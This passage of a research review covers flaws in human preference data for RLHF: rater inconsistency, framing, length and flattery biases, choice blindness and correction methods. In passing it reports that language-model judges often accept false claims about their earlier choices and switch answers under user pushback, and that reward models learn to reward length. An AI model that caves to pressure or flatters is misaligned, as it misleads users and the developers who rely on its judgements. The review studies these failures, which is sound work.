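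All 673 PluriHarms observations come from seven pairs of prompts, and in four of those pairs the two prompts differ in substance. For example, one prompt is about how a school records and shares grades, and its partner is about what personal details the school keeps. These four pairs produced more than half of the inconsistent scores. In the other three pairs, the two prompts are the same request in different words, yet 29% of the paired scores differed by more than 15 points and 17% by more than 30.

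Two of those three pairs show why the direction of a difference matters. In one pair, both prompts ask how to override a nuclear reactor's safety controls, and in the other, both ask how to find weaknesses in an app. In each pair, nearly a quarter of raters scored the two prompts more than 30 points apart. The app prompts had almost the same average scores (48.2 and 49.3), so the individual differences cancelled out. The reactor prompts averaged 79.6 and 64.7 because the wording pushed more raters one way than the other. The first reactor prompt, which mentions ignoring alarms, may really be a little worse. A single researcher decided which prompts were equivalent.

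For a stricter test, Ghafouri and colleagues narrowed PRISM's inconsistent pairs to 44 in which the same rater had scored an identical answer from the same model twice. The two scores differed by 35 points on average. They classed 25 cases as non-attitudes, 14 as constructed preferences, 4 as measurement artefacts and 1 as a genuine but unsettled preference. One rater scored a standard chatbot greeting 10, 50 and 100. Another gave 87 and 54 to a neutral reply about whether Kanye West is a good role model, which could seem either balanced or evasive. A third gave 47 and 1 to a reply that only repeated the user's question.

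These proportions are only suggestive. The researchers classified the cases themselves, partly by judging whether anyone could plausibly have a preference about the content, so it is not surprising that they classified all 18 cases of small talk as non-attitudes. They did the same with 7 of the 8 cases about facts, including a correct explanation of the rules of geocaching (a treasure-hunting game) that one rater scored 89 once and 15 another time. That rater may have had no opinion, or may have doubted the answer one time and known it was correct the other, or scored it against different answers on the screen. The sample contains only contradictory ratings, so it can't be used to estimate how many consistent ratings were non-attitudes.

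### Removing inconsistent raters

Ghafouri and colleagues then asked whether inconsistency changes the labels a developer ends up with. They grouped the PluriHarms prompts by theme, such as self-harm or privacy. For each rater and theme, they divided the variance of the rater's scores within the theme by the variance expected from a random set of the same number of that rater's scores. A ratio near 1 means the rater's scores within the theme are as scattered as their scores in general, and a lower ratio suggests a steadier view of the theme.

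The more consistent half of raters scored prompts about 13 points more harmful, on average, than the other half. The researchers also simulated panels of five raters, in which the majority decided whether each prompt scored above 50 for harm. According to the main text, removing the highly inconsistent raters changed the majority's decision for 18.6% of prompts.

The 18.6% may not be the share of labels that are wrong. The ratio measures how much a rater's scores vary across different prompts on one theme, not across repeated scorings of the same prompt. A rater who gives three privacy prompts 20, 50 and 90 therefore looks less steady than one who gives all three 95, but may be drawing careful distinctions. Dividing by the rater's own general spread reduces this problem but may not remove it, and what remains could explain part of the link between steadiness and severity. Some prompts are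 also so close to the 50-point line that any change of panel would flip them. An appendix lists 17 prompts that flipped when the panel came only from the steadier half of raters and 11 when it came only from the less steady half, but it does not explain how these counts relate to the 18.6%.

The finding still matters to developers because discarding inconsistent raters may change which opinion wins. Developers also could not easily avoid hiring such raters, since demographic, political and psychological traits predicted almost nothing about who would be inconsistent. The ratios varied smoothly instead of splitting raters into a good group and a bad one. On average, raters were more consistent within themes than chance would predict. Ghafouri and colleagues did not test whether removing the least consistent raters produces a better reward model.

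### Repeated moral choices

Two studies of kidney transplants repeated their questions on purpose, whereas the repeated items in PRISM and PluriHarms are partly accidental. Each question described two imaginary patients, and participants chose which one should receive the only available kidney. This task has the same form as a preference comparison, although the participants were not rating AI answers.

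Boerstler, Keswani and colleagues (2024), in *On The Stability of Moral Preferences*, asked people to judge 60 such pairs in each of ten sessions over two weeks. Six pairs appeared in every session, with the patients and their details reordered to make the pairs harder to recognise. The researchers analysed small samples of 19 people in a first study and 52 in a second. In the second study, participants chose the patient they usually favoured more than 99% of the time in easy cases and 86 to 88% of the time in contentious ones. Only 5 of the 52 never changed an answer to a repeated pair.

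Haste does not seem to explain the changes. On the contentious pairs, participants took an average of one to five seconds longer over answers that departed from their usual choice. After every choice, a window appeared where they could confirm it or go back, and they went back less than 2% of the time, even on the contentious pairs. If most of the changes had been misclicks, participants should have caught many of them at that point.

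A better explanation is that some of the choices were close. Boerstler and colleagues used each participant's answers to estimate how much weight that person gave to features such as years of life gained or time on the waiting list. Choices were less stable when the two patients' weighted totals were nearly equal. This kind of instability does little damage to a reward model, because the formula that turns choices into scores assumes that people choose less consistently between options they value almost equally. Someone who picks the same patient 87% of the time is behaving as if that patient scored ln(87/13), or about 1.9, higher than the other. A developer can therefore estimate how strong a preference is from how often the choice changes, provided that they ask more than once or ask many similar people.

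Boerstler and colleagues also fitted a statistical model to each session and compared the models' predictions across all possible pairs of patients. In the second study, two models of the same person agreed on 80% of cases, while models of different people agreed on 73%. Simulated participants who followed a fixed rule perfectly reached only 89% agreement, so some of the disagreement between models of the same person comes from fitting each model to only 60 answers. Even so, people differed enough from one day to another that a single session could easily exaggerate how much they differ from each other.

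Keswani, Cousins and colleagues (2025), in *Moral Change or Noise?*, repeated the exercise on a larger scale. They recruited 1,410 people for up to five sessions and analysed the 404 who gave valid responses in at least three. Participants departed from their usual answer 6% to 20% of the time on average, depending on the pair, and did so more often when the pair involved more trade-offs. People who drop out of a long study are probably less diligent than those who stay, so the rate among ordinary online workers may be higher.

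Models of the same participant also agreed less the further apart the sessions were. Random variation alone would not produce that pattern, because answers a day apart would differ as much as answers two weeks apart. Some participants seem to have changed how they decided. For instance, some relied on fewer features of the patients over successive sessions.

Keswani and colleagues call a change legitimate if it comes from a source such as new values or further reflection, and arbitrary if it comes from a source such as fatigue or wandering attention. A developer should follow legitimate changes and ignore arbitrary ones, but the choices look the same in both cases. Someone who stops considering a patient's drinking history may have concluded that it shouldn't matter, or may have grown tired of reading eight features per patient. Keswani and colleagues accept that records of choices are a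 poor way to learn why people changed their minds. Any deliberative protocol that records only a first and a final rating will have the same problem.

### Labels that other people would reverse

In other audits, new people judge the same items. In *Challenges and Future Directions of Data-Centric AI Alignment*, Yeh, Wang and colleagues (2025) had three members of their laboratory relabel 160 comparisons from Anthropic's 2022 dataset, half about helpfulness and half about harmlessness. Unlike the original raters, these three could also answer "both are good" or "both are bad".

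A majority of the three relabellers reversed the original label in 25% of cases and called both answers bad in another 25%. A reversal doesn't prove that the original rater was wrong. Although the relabellers knew the field and the dataset well, they agreed with one another only moderately (a kappa of 0.46), and members of one laboratory may share tastes that the public doesn't. But some of the original labels are hard to defend. One user said that board games were a great idea for a date and asked for other suggestions. The original rater preferred an answer that only talked about board games to one that suggested dancing, hiking and cooking together.

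Yeh and colleagues traced the comparisons on which their relabellers disagreed to several causes:

| Cause | Share of low-agreement comparisons |
|---|---|
| Different thresholds (how bad must a flaw be to count?) | 37% |
| Different criteria (a direct answer or a clarifying question?) | 29% |
| A subjective request with too little context | 28% |
| Misinformation or irrelevance in both answers | 4% |
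| Plain mislabelling | 2% |

The 2% figure covers only cases that divided the group, so it is not the error rate for all preference labels. Three careful people will usually agree about an obvious mistake, which keeps it out of those cases. Outright mistakes should be more common among the labels that the group reversed, but Yeh and colleagues do not give a breakdown for those.

Among the comparisons where both answers were bad, both contained harmful suggestions in 39% and false or irrelevant material in 36%. There were only about 40 such comparisons, so each percentage rests on about 15 cases. The original raters had to pick a winner. If they thought neither answer was acceptable, the form recorded a preference they did not hold, and they may have chosen based on some trivial detail. Adding an option to reject both answers might fix this problem with less effort than discussion.

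Zhang and colleagues also examined comparisons that split raters. They sorted the causes into ten categories under four headings: underspecified tasks, response style, refusals and errors. Disagreements under the first three headings need not involve a mistake. For example, two raters may read an ambiguous request differently and both judge sensibly. Disagreement about whether a chatbot should refuse a request may reflect different values, although one rater could also be misinformed about the danger.

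Raters can agree on a criterion but mean different things by it. In *What Do People Actually Want From AI?*, Sepúlveda Coelho and Hale (2026) analysed 1,500 statements in which PRISM participants described how an AI model should behave. Truthfulness was the most common request, appearing in 49% of the statements, while most other values appeared in fewer than a quarter. But some people who wanted truthfulness wanted claims with sources, others wanted expert opinions, and some wanted unpopular views. If asked which answer is "more truthful", these people would judge by different standards. The statements averaged 40 words, so they may reflect what came to mind first, and the two human coders agreed only moderately about which values each statement contained (a kappa of 0.49).

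This difference in meaning is measurement bias if the developer had one of those senses in mind. But once the developer explains the intended sense, some raters may object that it is the wrong one. Their disagreement may then be genuine, since the wording of the form is no longer the problem.

### Length, confidence and agreement

Evidence about irrelevant factors usually starts with a correlation between a surface feature and high ratings. Researchers had identified three well-known examples by 2024. Singhal and co-authors found that longer answers tended to win in preference datasets. Hosking and co-authors found that people judged assertive answers to be more factual than they were, much like Ben's mistake about paracetamol. In a study of flattery in AI systems, Sharma and co-authors found that answers matching the user's views were more likely to win in existing preference data.

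Chen, Zheng and Zhu (2026), in *Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards*, compared such influences with what people say they want. PRISM participants had rated the importance of attributes such as factuality, helpfulness and safety before they scored any answers. Chen and colleagues analysed 29,347 scores from 1,396 of these participants, comparing answers to the same prompt while holding constant the model that wrote the answer, the answer's position on the screen and the other features they measured.

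Length had the strongest association with the scores, although the survey had not asked about it. An answer one standard deviation longer scored 5.6 points higher on the 100-point scale. Relevance to the prompt added 3.7 points, lists and headings added 1.9, and refusal language subtracted 2.1. In later turns, where participants compared two answers from the same model, length still had the largest effect but added only 1.8 points.

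Participants who said they valued an attribute gave higher scores to models that other participants thought were strong on it. Models that seemed strong on one attribute tended to seem strong on all of them, but the link remained after the researchers removed this common element. When the researchers instead computed a measure of each attribute from the text, those who cared most about the attribute gave almost no extra weight to the measure, but these measures were crude. For factuality, the researchers counted numbers and capitalised words, which a false answer can contain as easily as a true one. A gap between what people say they value and what they reward may therefore come from the auditor's measure and not from the rater.

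A preference for length is not always an error. Some people like detail, and for them length is a matter of taste. Participants who had asked for shorter answers in earlier conversations gave length less weight in later ones. Chen and colleagues found that the average weight on length was 0.23 on their scale, with a standard deviation between people of 0.17. If the weights follow a bell curve, about one person in eleven prefers shorter answers, other things being equal. Length becomes an irrelevant factor when it makes an answer look more accurate than it is. Chen and colleagues could not check for that because they did not verify the answers. Participants perceived longer answers as more factual and informative, and some of those answers must have been.

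The reasons participants gave would not help an auditor much here. They were strongly associated with participants' impressions of how well the answer had done on the attribute in question (a standardised association of 0.55), but had almost no connection with its length (0.03). Participants gave the reasons and the impressions together, after the conversation, which probably strengthened the first association. But a rater who finds a long answer informative will say "informative", whether the extra length added information or only seemed to. In experiments on "choice blindness", people have even given reasons for choices they never made.

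To separate length from content, a researcher has to change one and keep the other the same, as in the matched rewrite of the paracetamol answers. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues, 2025) used a language model to rewrite answers so that they exaggerated one of five features: length, list formatting, jargon, flattery or vagueness. The rewrites changed everything else as little as possible. People then judged 100 pairs for each feature, with three judgements per pair.

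The human raters slightly disfavored the exaggerated answers. Across the five features, the correlation between having more of a feature and winning the human vote was −0.12. For reward models judging the same pairs, the correlation was +0.36. The reward models and the human raters disagreed in about 39% of cases. The reward models came close to the human verdicts only on list formatting.

The reward models could have learned this bias from data that contained little human error. In a sample of their training data, when only one of two answers used a list, that answer won 65.5% of the time. Good answers may often happen to use lists, so a model can learn to reward lists that add nothing, even if the raters had good reasons for every choice. More thoughtful raters would not prevent this, but including comparisons in which the list doesn't improve the answer might. When Bharadwaj and colleagues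 trained reward models further on matched pairs that marked the answer with the exaggerated feature as the loser, the models' average rate of disagreement with human judgements fell from 39.4% to 32.5%.

The study probably underestimates how much flattery sways human raters. People chose flattering answers about half the time, compared with 75 to 85% for language models acting as judges. But a language model had written the opinions in those prompts, so the answers did not flatter the raters themselves. Flattery may work better on raters who receive it directly, as in the Anthropic job.

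### Tired or distressed raters

Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk (2026), in *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data*, propose that the irrelevant factors affecting preference data may include the rater's own condition as well as features of the answer. They suggest that stressful or distressing work changes what people reward. For example, someone who has spent weeks labelling violent material might come to favour answers that offer immediate and intense emotional reassurance.

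If an answer's score in the usual Bradley–Terry formula depends on the rater's state, the dataset reflects an average of the resulting probabilities over all the raters' states. Suppose a rested rater is indifferent between a warm answer and a plain one, while a strained rater prefers the warm one 70% of the time. If strained raters supply 40% of the labels, the warm answer wins 0.6 × 50% + 0.4 × 70% = 58% of comparisons. The reward model will then score the warm answer higher by ln(58/42), or about 0.32, even though rested raters don't prefer it. If strain pushed half the strained raters towards warmth and the other half equally far away from it, the effects would cancel out.

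Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk present no data that test this hypothesis, but they state five testable predictions and propose auditing the output of publicly available models for the reassuring style. Most public evidence of psychological strain among such workers comes from content moderation and safety labelling, not from comparing chatbot answers. Strain could carry over if the same people do both jobs.

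Such an audit could show that the style exists but could not easily identify its cause, since developers may have wanted a warm chatbot. Comparing the same rater's choices early and late in a shift would test the idea more directly. Public datasets sometimes include timestamps but usually lack records of workload, breaks or what the rater had seen beforehand.

### Whether the same raters would correct themselves

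None of these audits prompted the original raters to reconsider their judgments. In Yeh and colleagues' study, other people gave the second opinion, so a reversed label may reflect a mistake the first rater would readily admit or a view they would defend. In PRISM and the kidney studies, the same people gave the repeated ratings, but nobody pointed out their contradictions or asked them to resolve them.

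Boerstler and colleagues' study comes closest to testing deliberation. Participants could change their answer in a confirmation window, but they received no new fact, argument or reminder of what they had chosen before, and they almost always stood by their answer. This suggests that merely asking "are you sure?" changes few answers, at least within seconds of the choice. Ghafouri and colleagues suggest that genuine but unsettled preferences "may crystallize with deliberation", but they base that category on a single case out of 44 and did not test whether deliberation helps. To find out which errors deliberation can correct, researchers would have to go back to the people who gave the ratings, offer them time, evidence or an opposing argument, and see which answers they change.

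## Experiments on raters working alone

In experiments on people who judge alone, researchers have encouraged them to think harder about the same question, by offering more money or having them write down their reasons. They have also changed what people think about, by rewording the question or supplying information. In the paracetamol example, thinking harder would do little for Clara, who is already sure of six grams. The experiments suggest that she is fairly typical. Extra thought mostly corrects slips that people can catch by checking their own work. Correcting other errors takes a better question or a missing fact, and someone has to know which is needed.

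### More thought and more money

Framing seems a shallow influence on choices, so more thought might reduce it. In *Deep Thoughts and Shallow Frames*, LeBoeuf and Shafir (2003) gave 365 Princeton students up to seven decision problems. The best known offers two programmes against a disease that is expected to kill 600 people. One programme saves 200 people for certain, and the other has a one-in-three chance of saving all 600 and otherwise saves nobody. A second version describes the same programmes by the number who die. Each student saw only one version of any problem. Half had to explain their choices in writing, and all filled in a questionnaire on need for cognition, which is how much a person enjoys effortful thinking.

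Wording changed the answers to all seven problems. In the disease problem, 28% of students chose the gamble when they read about lives saved and 68% when they read about deaths. Neither writing a reason nor being thoughtful by disposition reliably weakened the effect. In a choice between surgery and radiation for cancer, the wording had a clear effect only on students who had to justify themselves. That may be chance, since it was the only significant result among 28 tests of this kind. Writing a reason might not help because a student who has just read about 400 deaths will probably write about those deaths.

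In a second study, 292 students answered both versions of two problems, with up to 50 minutes of other tasks in between. On the disease problem, 79% of the more thoughtful half chose the same programme both times, compared with 65% of the rest. Yet the wording had swayed the first answers of both groups equally. The more thoughtful students seem to have recognised the question the second time and repeated an answer that the first wording had influenced. LeBoeuf and Shafir call this consistency "an artifact of sorts". An auditor who looks for raters who contradict themselves would mistake these students for people with firm preferences.

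Some earlier experiments found that asking people to justify their choices reduces framing effects. In one, participants had to think about the disease problem for 50 minutes before choosing, and an 18-point gap between its two versions still remained. Later work found no framing effect among people who both enjoy thinking and are good at mathematics, though asking for reasons again made no difference. A developer could perhaps recruit such people, but it could hardly give raters 50 minutes per comparison.

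In *Cognitive Biases*, Enke, Gneezy and colleagues (2023) tested whether people in experiments make mistakes because they don't try hard enough. They studied 1,236 university students in Nairobi, where a research budget could pay for very large rewards. Some students could earn a bonus of about $1.30 for a correct answer and others about $130, more than the median student's monthly income. All the tasks had correct answers. In one, students had to find the price of a ball, given that a bat and a ball cost 110 shillings together and the bat costs 100 more than the ball. Many people say the ball costs 10 shillings, but it costs 5.

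Students playing for the large bonus of $130 took about 40% longer, so they evidently tried harder. They did better only on questions like the bat and ball, where the first answer that comes to mind is wrong and a little arithmetic shows it, and the gain was only about a fifth of a standard deviation. The large bonus made no detectable difference on the other tasks, which included estimating a quantity after seeing an irrelevant number (a test for "anchoring") and working out how likely a disease is after a positive test. Depending on the task, between 40% and 90% of answers were still wrong at the highest stakes. Students playing for the large bonus were no more confident than the others, so they may have sensed how little the extra effort helped.

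Low pay probably still matters for rating work. The Nairobi tasks called for reasoning and estimation, whereas a rater with a search engine can find more facts by trying harder. Higher pay might well have led Anthropic's workers in 2022 to click on more suspect links. It would be less likely to stop a polished answer from seeming more accurate than it is, or to teach someone how to reason about probabilities.

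### Analysing one's reasons

Thinking about reasons can even move people further from experts' judgement. Wilson and Schooler (1991), in *Thinking too much*, compared 49 students' preferences among strawberry jams with experts' ratings. Students who analysed the reasons for their preferences agreed less with the experts than students who just gave their preferences. In a second study, 243 students considered which college courses to take. Students who analysed their reasons or evaluated every attribute of every course made choices that matched expert opinion less well than the choices of students who did neither.

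The usual explanation is that people write down what is easy to put into words. According to JoVE's *Thinking Too Much Impairs Decision-Making*, a teaching guide to the jam experiment, Wilson and Schooler suggested that introspection drew attention to salient but irrelevant features. If Ben had to list reasons for preferring the long answer about paracetamol, he could easily make this mistake. He would cite its detail and tidy layout and overlook the wrong dose, because he doesn't know it is wrong.

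Disagreeing with experts is not always an error, though. If a student likes a runny jam and an expert doesn't, it is hard to say who is mistaken, and Bernheim would call the student's judgement a direct one. Expert opinion is a more sensible standard for courses, whose quality a student can't experience in advance. The jam study was also small, so it is better evidence that analysis can change a preference than that it generally makes preferences worse.

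Still, the course study resembles some modern rating work, such as HelpSteer3-Preference, where raters gave scores and justifications before comparing answers. Developers usually add such steps hoping for more careful judgements. They could test whether the steps help by having some raters compare the answers without them and checking both groups' choices against known facts.

### Reflecting on one's own position

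In *Label from Somewhere*, Arzberger, Offerman and colleagues (2026) asked 30 crowd workers to consider how their own background affected their judgements, an approach they call reflexive annotating. It is nearly the opposite of filtering out workers with strong opinions, which some crowd-work projects have done to deal with bias. The workers first listed aspects of their identity and described how these had shaped their lives. They then rated the fairness of a job advertisement and a skincare advertisement, going by intuition. Finally, they returned to each text, highlighted the passages that had mattered, linked each passage to part of their identity and explained the link.

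Some workers noticed things they had missed. One woman rated the job advertisement "very fair", then observed that its requirement for native English speakers could exclude bilingual people who speak English perfectly. She had overlooked a consequence, a fault of information or reasoning, and a second reading with a specific task was enough for her to see it. Others recognised gaps that reflection could not fill. A white man said he sometimes found it hard to relate to the experiences of ethnic minorities, but he could not work out from this what they would think of the advertisements.

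The reasons also revealed disagreements that a score would hide. One woman wrote that the skincare advertisement's promise of "flawless fairness" made her feel good because she was unhappy with her skin. Another took the phrase to mean that she was not pretty enough. Neither had misread the text, and more reflection would not obviously lead them to agree. But a reader could not always take the explanations at face value. A third woman criticised the advertisement for excluding people on low incomes, then labelled her comment "gender".

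Some workers withdrew from the exercise. One wrote only the word "Women", and another gave an answer that seemed unrelated to the task. In follow-up interviews with five of the workers, one spoke of painful childhood memories and another of guilt about privilege. The average session took 32 minutes. At the study's pay of £9 an hour, judgements of two short texts cost £4.80, although much of the time went on preparation that workers might not need to repeat.

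Arzberger and colleagues had no comparison group that only reread the advertisements, so it is unclear whether thinking about identity helped or whether rereading alone would have done as much. Workers also gave their scores before the main reflection, so a developer who collected only those scores would have missed the woman's second thoughts about the job advertisement.

### Reasons for choices that nobody made

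Protocols that require raters to give a reason often rely on the assumption that a person who can explain a choice must have meant it. Experiments on choice blindness test this assumption by secretly replacing what someone chose. In the original experiment, published in 2005, participants chose between photographs of faces, and the experimenters then handed them the one they had rejected. Participants noticed only 13% of the swaps at the time, and many explained in detail why they had chosen a face they had rejected.

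In *Aligning to Illusions*, Wu (2026) repeated the trick with preference data. Fifty people recruited through the research platform Prolific each compared 20 pairs of chatbot answers from Anthropic's dataset. After half of the comparisons, participants saw a new page with one answer under the heading "You selected this response as the better one" and were asked to justify the choice. Four of these pages showed the answer the participant had rejected. The pages had no A or B label and did not show the other answer, so participants had to rely on memory.

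They objected to 18 of the 200 swaps, or 9%. Wu used AI models to sort the 200 justifications by which answer they referred to:

| What the justification referred to | Number | Example |
|---|---|---|
| The swap itself | 18 | "This is not the answer I selected" |
| The answer the participant had chosen | 69 | Praise for details about Columbus that were missing from the answer on screen |
| The rejected answer on screen | 42 | Praise for a list of steps that appeared only in that answer |
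| Neither answer in particular | 71 | "Good response. I like it" |

The 42 justifications in the third row are the most striking. One participant compared two explanations of why Lucifer is called the morning star and chose the one that traced the name to the planet Venus. The next page showed the other explanation, which stated that Lucifer is a planet, and the participant praised it for giving "specific and accurate information".

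The figure of 91% unnoticed swaps probably overstates how often people missed the change. Wu counted a swap as noticed only if the participant explicitly said that the wrong answer was on the screen, so a participant who just criticised that answer was counted as having missed the swap. Eleven people objected at least once, and nine others described the swap only in a questionnaire afterwards. Some may have suspected a fault in the website and not bothered to complain. The 69 cases in which the justification fitted the original choice are also ambiguous, because those participants may have remembered their reasons and written them down without rereading the page.

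Participants in this last group, who still gave the right reasons after a swap, seem to have had a preference, so the experiment doesn't show that the original choices were empty. It does show that a justification can't be taken as proof of a preference. When participants didn't notice a swap, their justifications were about as long as genuine ones and took about as long to write, so a quality checker who looked for effort would have accepted both. Even a reason that fits the answer proves little, since participants gave fitting reasons for answers they had rejected.

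Asking raters to explain a choice they did not make can also create a preference for it. In earlier experiments, people who were given a face they had not chosen sometimes preferred it in later choices, and people whose political answers the experimenters had secretly reversed changed how they intended to vote. A deliberative protocol often reminds raters of their first choice before asking them to defend or reconsider it. If software displays the wrong choice, some raters may adopt it. A similar fault occurred in UltraFeedback, a widely used preference dataset, where a scoring bug led to the wrong winner in nearly half of the examples. People found the bug only months after release.

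A safer page would keep both answers visible. Wu also suggests asking raters to state their criteria before they choose, which at least prevents them from inventing criteria to suit the result. A justification can still help find errors even if it can't confirm a preference. If Clara writes that the short answer is needlessly strict because the limit is six grams, anyone who knows the actual limit can correct her.

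### What swapped labels do to AI judges and reward models

In the second experiment, Wu tried the trick on 15 language models, all older or smaller than the leading models of late 2026. Each model compared two answers and gave its reasons, and the next message calmly thanked it for choosing the other one. Nine models accepted this false statement at most 1.5% of the time, and the other six accepted it between 4% and 33% of the time. But unlike the human participants, the models could reread their earlier replies. When Wu allowed only "A" or "B" in the first reply, four of the 15 models became significantly easier to mislead. One of them, DeepSeek-R1, went from accepting 1.5% of the false statements to 52%.

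Open disagreement changed the models' choices much more often than misreporting those choices did. When the user correctly named the model's choice but said the other answer was much better, the typical model switched to that answer 91% of the time. Replacing human raters with these models would therefore have replaced one weakness with another, at least in any procedure that lets someone argue with the judge.

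The third experiment measured how wrong labels affect a reward model. Wu reversed a random share of the labels in Anthropic's dataset, from 10% to 50%, instead of using the human swaps, and trained two small reward models on the result. The usual test of a reward model is its accuracy, meaning how often it gives the higher score to the answer that people preferred. In the smaller model, reversing 10% of the labels reduced accuracy by 0.9 percentage points, and reversing 30% reduced it by 4.5 points. The average gap between the two answers' scores shrank much faster, halving when about 16% of the labels were reversed for the smaller model and about 33% for the larger one.

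The Bradley–Terry formula explains most of this difference. Suppose raters prefer answer A to answer B 90% of the time, so the fitted gap in score is ln(90/10), or 2.2. If 10% of labels are then reversed at random, A wins 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 82% of comparisons, and the gap shrinks by almost a third, to ln(82/18), or about 1.5. A still scores higher, and accuracy depends only on which answer scores higher. If half the labels are reversed, every pair is a tie and the labels contain no information.

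Wu then used the reward models to pick the best of up to 64 answers to each of 200 prompts, and scored the picks with a model trained on the original labels. With half the labels reversed, the picks were inevitably no better than random ones. But the corrupted model's own scores kept rising as it had more answers to choose from, which is more worrying because a developer could mistake the rise for progress. Its scores had also come to follow the length of the answers, although its training labels were pure noise.

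Reversing 30% of labels did far more harm when Wu chose the pairs with the smallest gaps in score than when he chose those with the largest. He argues that choice blindness is most common on pairs with small gaps, but his evidence comes from the language models, not the human raters. The human experiment also gives no estimate of how many labels are wrong in a real dataset. Participants had already clicked on the answer they wanted when the page changed, so their labels would have been wrong only if the website had stored the swapped answer or let them revise their choice to match.

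### A better question

In the Nairobi experiment, changing the setting of a logic puzzle was cheaper than raising the stakes a hundredfold, to a month's income, and improved accuracy far more. In one version, students saw four cards marked 3, 8, green and brown, and had to choose which to turn over to test the rule that every even number has a green back. The answer is the 8 and the brown card, and 14% of responses were correct. Another version used the same logic but asked which drinkers in a bar to check to enforce a minimum age of 18: someone drinking beer, someone drinking soda, a 16-year-old or a 25-year-old. In that version, 57% of responses were correct.

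Enke and colleagues also reworded a question about how likely a woman is to have breast cancer after a positive mammogram. One version used percentages. Of women screened at 40, 1% have cancer, and the mammogram is positive for 80% of those who have it and 9.6% of those who don't. Most students gave answers that were much too high. The other version used counts and a diagram. Of 1,000 women, 10 have cancer and 8 of those test positive, while about 95 of the other 990 also test positive. The chance is therefore 8 in 103, or roughly 8%. Across this question and a similar one about car accidents, 11% of answers were approximately correct with percentages and 26% with counts.

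Presenting the question more clearly reduced faulty reasoning here, although most people still got the cancer question wrong. The change worked because the researchers already knew the answer and which presentation would make it easier to see. A developer could do the same for difficulties it already knows about, for instance by asking raters to check a medical answer against a table of counts.

Errors can also arise when the rater and the developer understand a question differently, as Anna and the researchers did. Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues (2025), in *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF*, studied this problem in a simple computer game. A delivery vehicle loses a point for every move and gains one for each coin and 50 for reaching its destination. Participants learned these rules, watched pairs of short paths and said which they preferred.

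Suppose the vehicle starts six moves from its destination. On one path it makes three moves towards the destination and scores −3. On the other it makes three moves away, picks up a coin and scores −2. A rater who adds up the points prefers the second path, while a rater who judges the quality of the decisions prefers the first, because the vehicle can still finish with 44 points, compared with 39 on the second. Both raters want the vehicle to score well overall, but an algorithm designed for raters who add up points will infer the wrong values from raters who judge decisions, which is measurement bias.

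Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues tried three remedies: displaying the relevant total beside each path, teaching participants to calculate it, and changing only the question. The first two made choices fit the intended rule much more closely. Changing "Which path do you prefer?" to "Which path has better immediate outcomes?" shifted choices slightly towards adding up points. Asking "Which path reflects better decision-making?" shifted them too little to distinguish from chance. Only nine people answered each version of the question, so the experiment could easily have missed a moderate effect.

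Training also had drawbacks. People trained to judge decisions in one game did not follow the rule any better in a second game, and they reported more trouble concentrating than people trained to add up points. Even when participants trained to add up points did so, the algorithm learned worse rewards from their choices than from those of untrained participants, apparently because point totals left the true rewards ambiguous. Checking that raters follow the developer's instructions is therefore a poor substitute for checking what the model learns.

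These particular rules mostly coincide for a single chatbot answer. They differ when raters judge an AI agent over many steps, because a bad decision may turn out well by luck. More generally, a chatbot developer can sometimes remove Anna's error by showing her exactly what to compare, but rewording alone may help less than one would hope.

### Better facts about the system

A rater who judges an AI agent may also need to know what it can do. Dandekar, Deshmukh and colleagues (2025), in *A Descriptive and Normative Theory of Human Beliefs in RLHF*, give the example of a self-driving car that can take a short road along a cliff or a longer one inland. The cliff road is better if the car steers perfectly. A rater with sound values who overestimates the car's steering could still prefer the cliff road, and that preference could train the car to drive over the edge.

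In a simplified setting, Dandekar and colleagues prove a limit on how much a rater's error can reduce the agent's reward. If the rater's belief about the value of one action differs by δ from the belief that would produce the best-trained agent, the agent loses at most δ/(1 − γ) in expected total reward. A reward is multiplied by γ, a number below 1, for each step it is delayed. If γ is 0.9, an error of one point reduces expected total reward by at most ten points. The proof assumes that the rater otherwise chooses without noise and that the agent follows every preference exactly.

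They also simulated raters with different beliefs about how often an agent would slip and move at random. An agent that never slipped earned 7.9 points on average when the rater knew this, but only 1.7 when the rater assumed it would slip 30% of the time. True beliefs usually gave the best results, though not always. An agent that slipped 10% of the time earned 3.1 points with a rater who thought it never slipped and 1.5 with a rater who knew the true rate.

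To test whether real people's beliefs affect their ratings, the researchers showed one group a video of a simulated car driving well and another group a video of it drifting across lanes and crashing. A third group saw no video. Everyone then compared faster and more cautious driving in 15 pairs of clips. After quality checks, the analysis covered 138 people and included only the answers they were extremely confident about. People who had seen the crashes chose caution more often than people who had seen the good driving (p = 0.015), but the effect was small. Neither group differed significantly from the group that saw no video.

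The videos changed raters' beliefs about the car, and those beliefs changed their ratings. The experiment did not show that anyone's beliefs became more accurate, because the researchers had picked the videos to make the car look good or bad. A developer could mislead raters in the same way by hiding an agent's failures. Dandekar and colleagues recommend telling raters about known limitations and showing them a representative sample of the agent's recent behaviour. This recommendation would need a test that compares raters' beliefs with what the agent can actually do.

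### Giving suspect comparisons less weight

A developer can also leave the rater alone and correct the data afterwards. Horter, Markham and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality*, ask an AI judge how likely it is that a rater's choice reflects a known bias, and then reduce the influence of suspect choices on the reward model. They do this through β, the measure of reliability in the standard model of imperfect choice. Developers normally use one β for all comparisons. Horter and colleagues calculate a separate one for each:

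β = 1 / (1 + e^(−k(θ − D)))

D is the judge's estimate, from 0 to 1, that the choice was biased. θ is the value of D at which β falls to one half, and k sets how sharply β falls. If θ is 0.5 and k is 10, a choice with a D of 0.1 gets a β of 0.98, and a choice with a D of 0.9 gets a β of 0.02. If the two answers start with equal scores, the first choice pushes those scores apart about 55 times as hard as the second, though the second stays in the dataset.

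Horter and colleagues tested the method, without human raters, on questions designed to provoke errors such as anchoring. They trained a language model on comparisons constructed so that the biased answer won three times out of four. On the larger of two sets of questions, the model was correct 42% of the time before this training, about 2% after ordinary training, and 68% after training with the new method.

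These gains are large, but they depended on how reliably the judge identified each bias. Accuracy rose by over 80 percentage points for biases that the judge identified more than 85% of the time, but barely changed for the four that it identified less than 55% of the time. The researchers also used a small set of questions with known answers to correct the judge where it was systematically backwards. In effect, the method transferred the judge's ability to identify the right answers into the reward model. A developer with such a judge might reasonably use it to compare the answers directly, without the biased votes.

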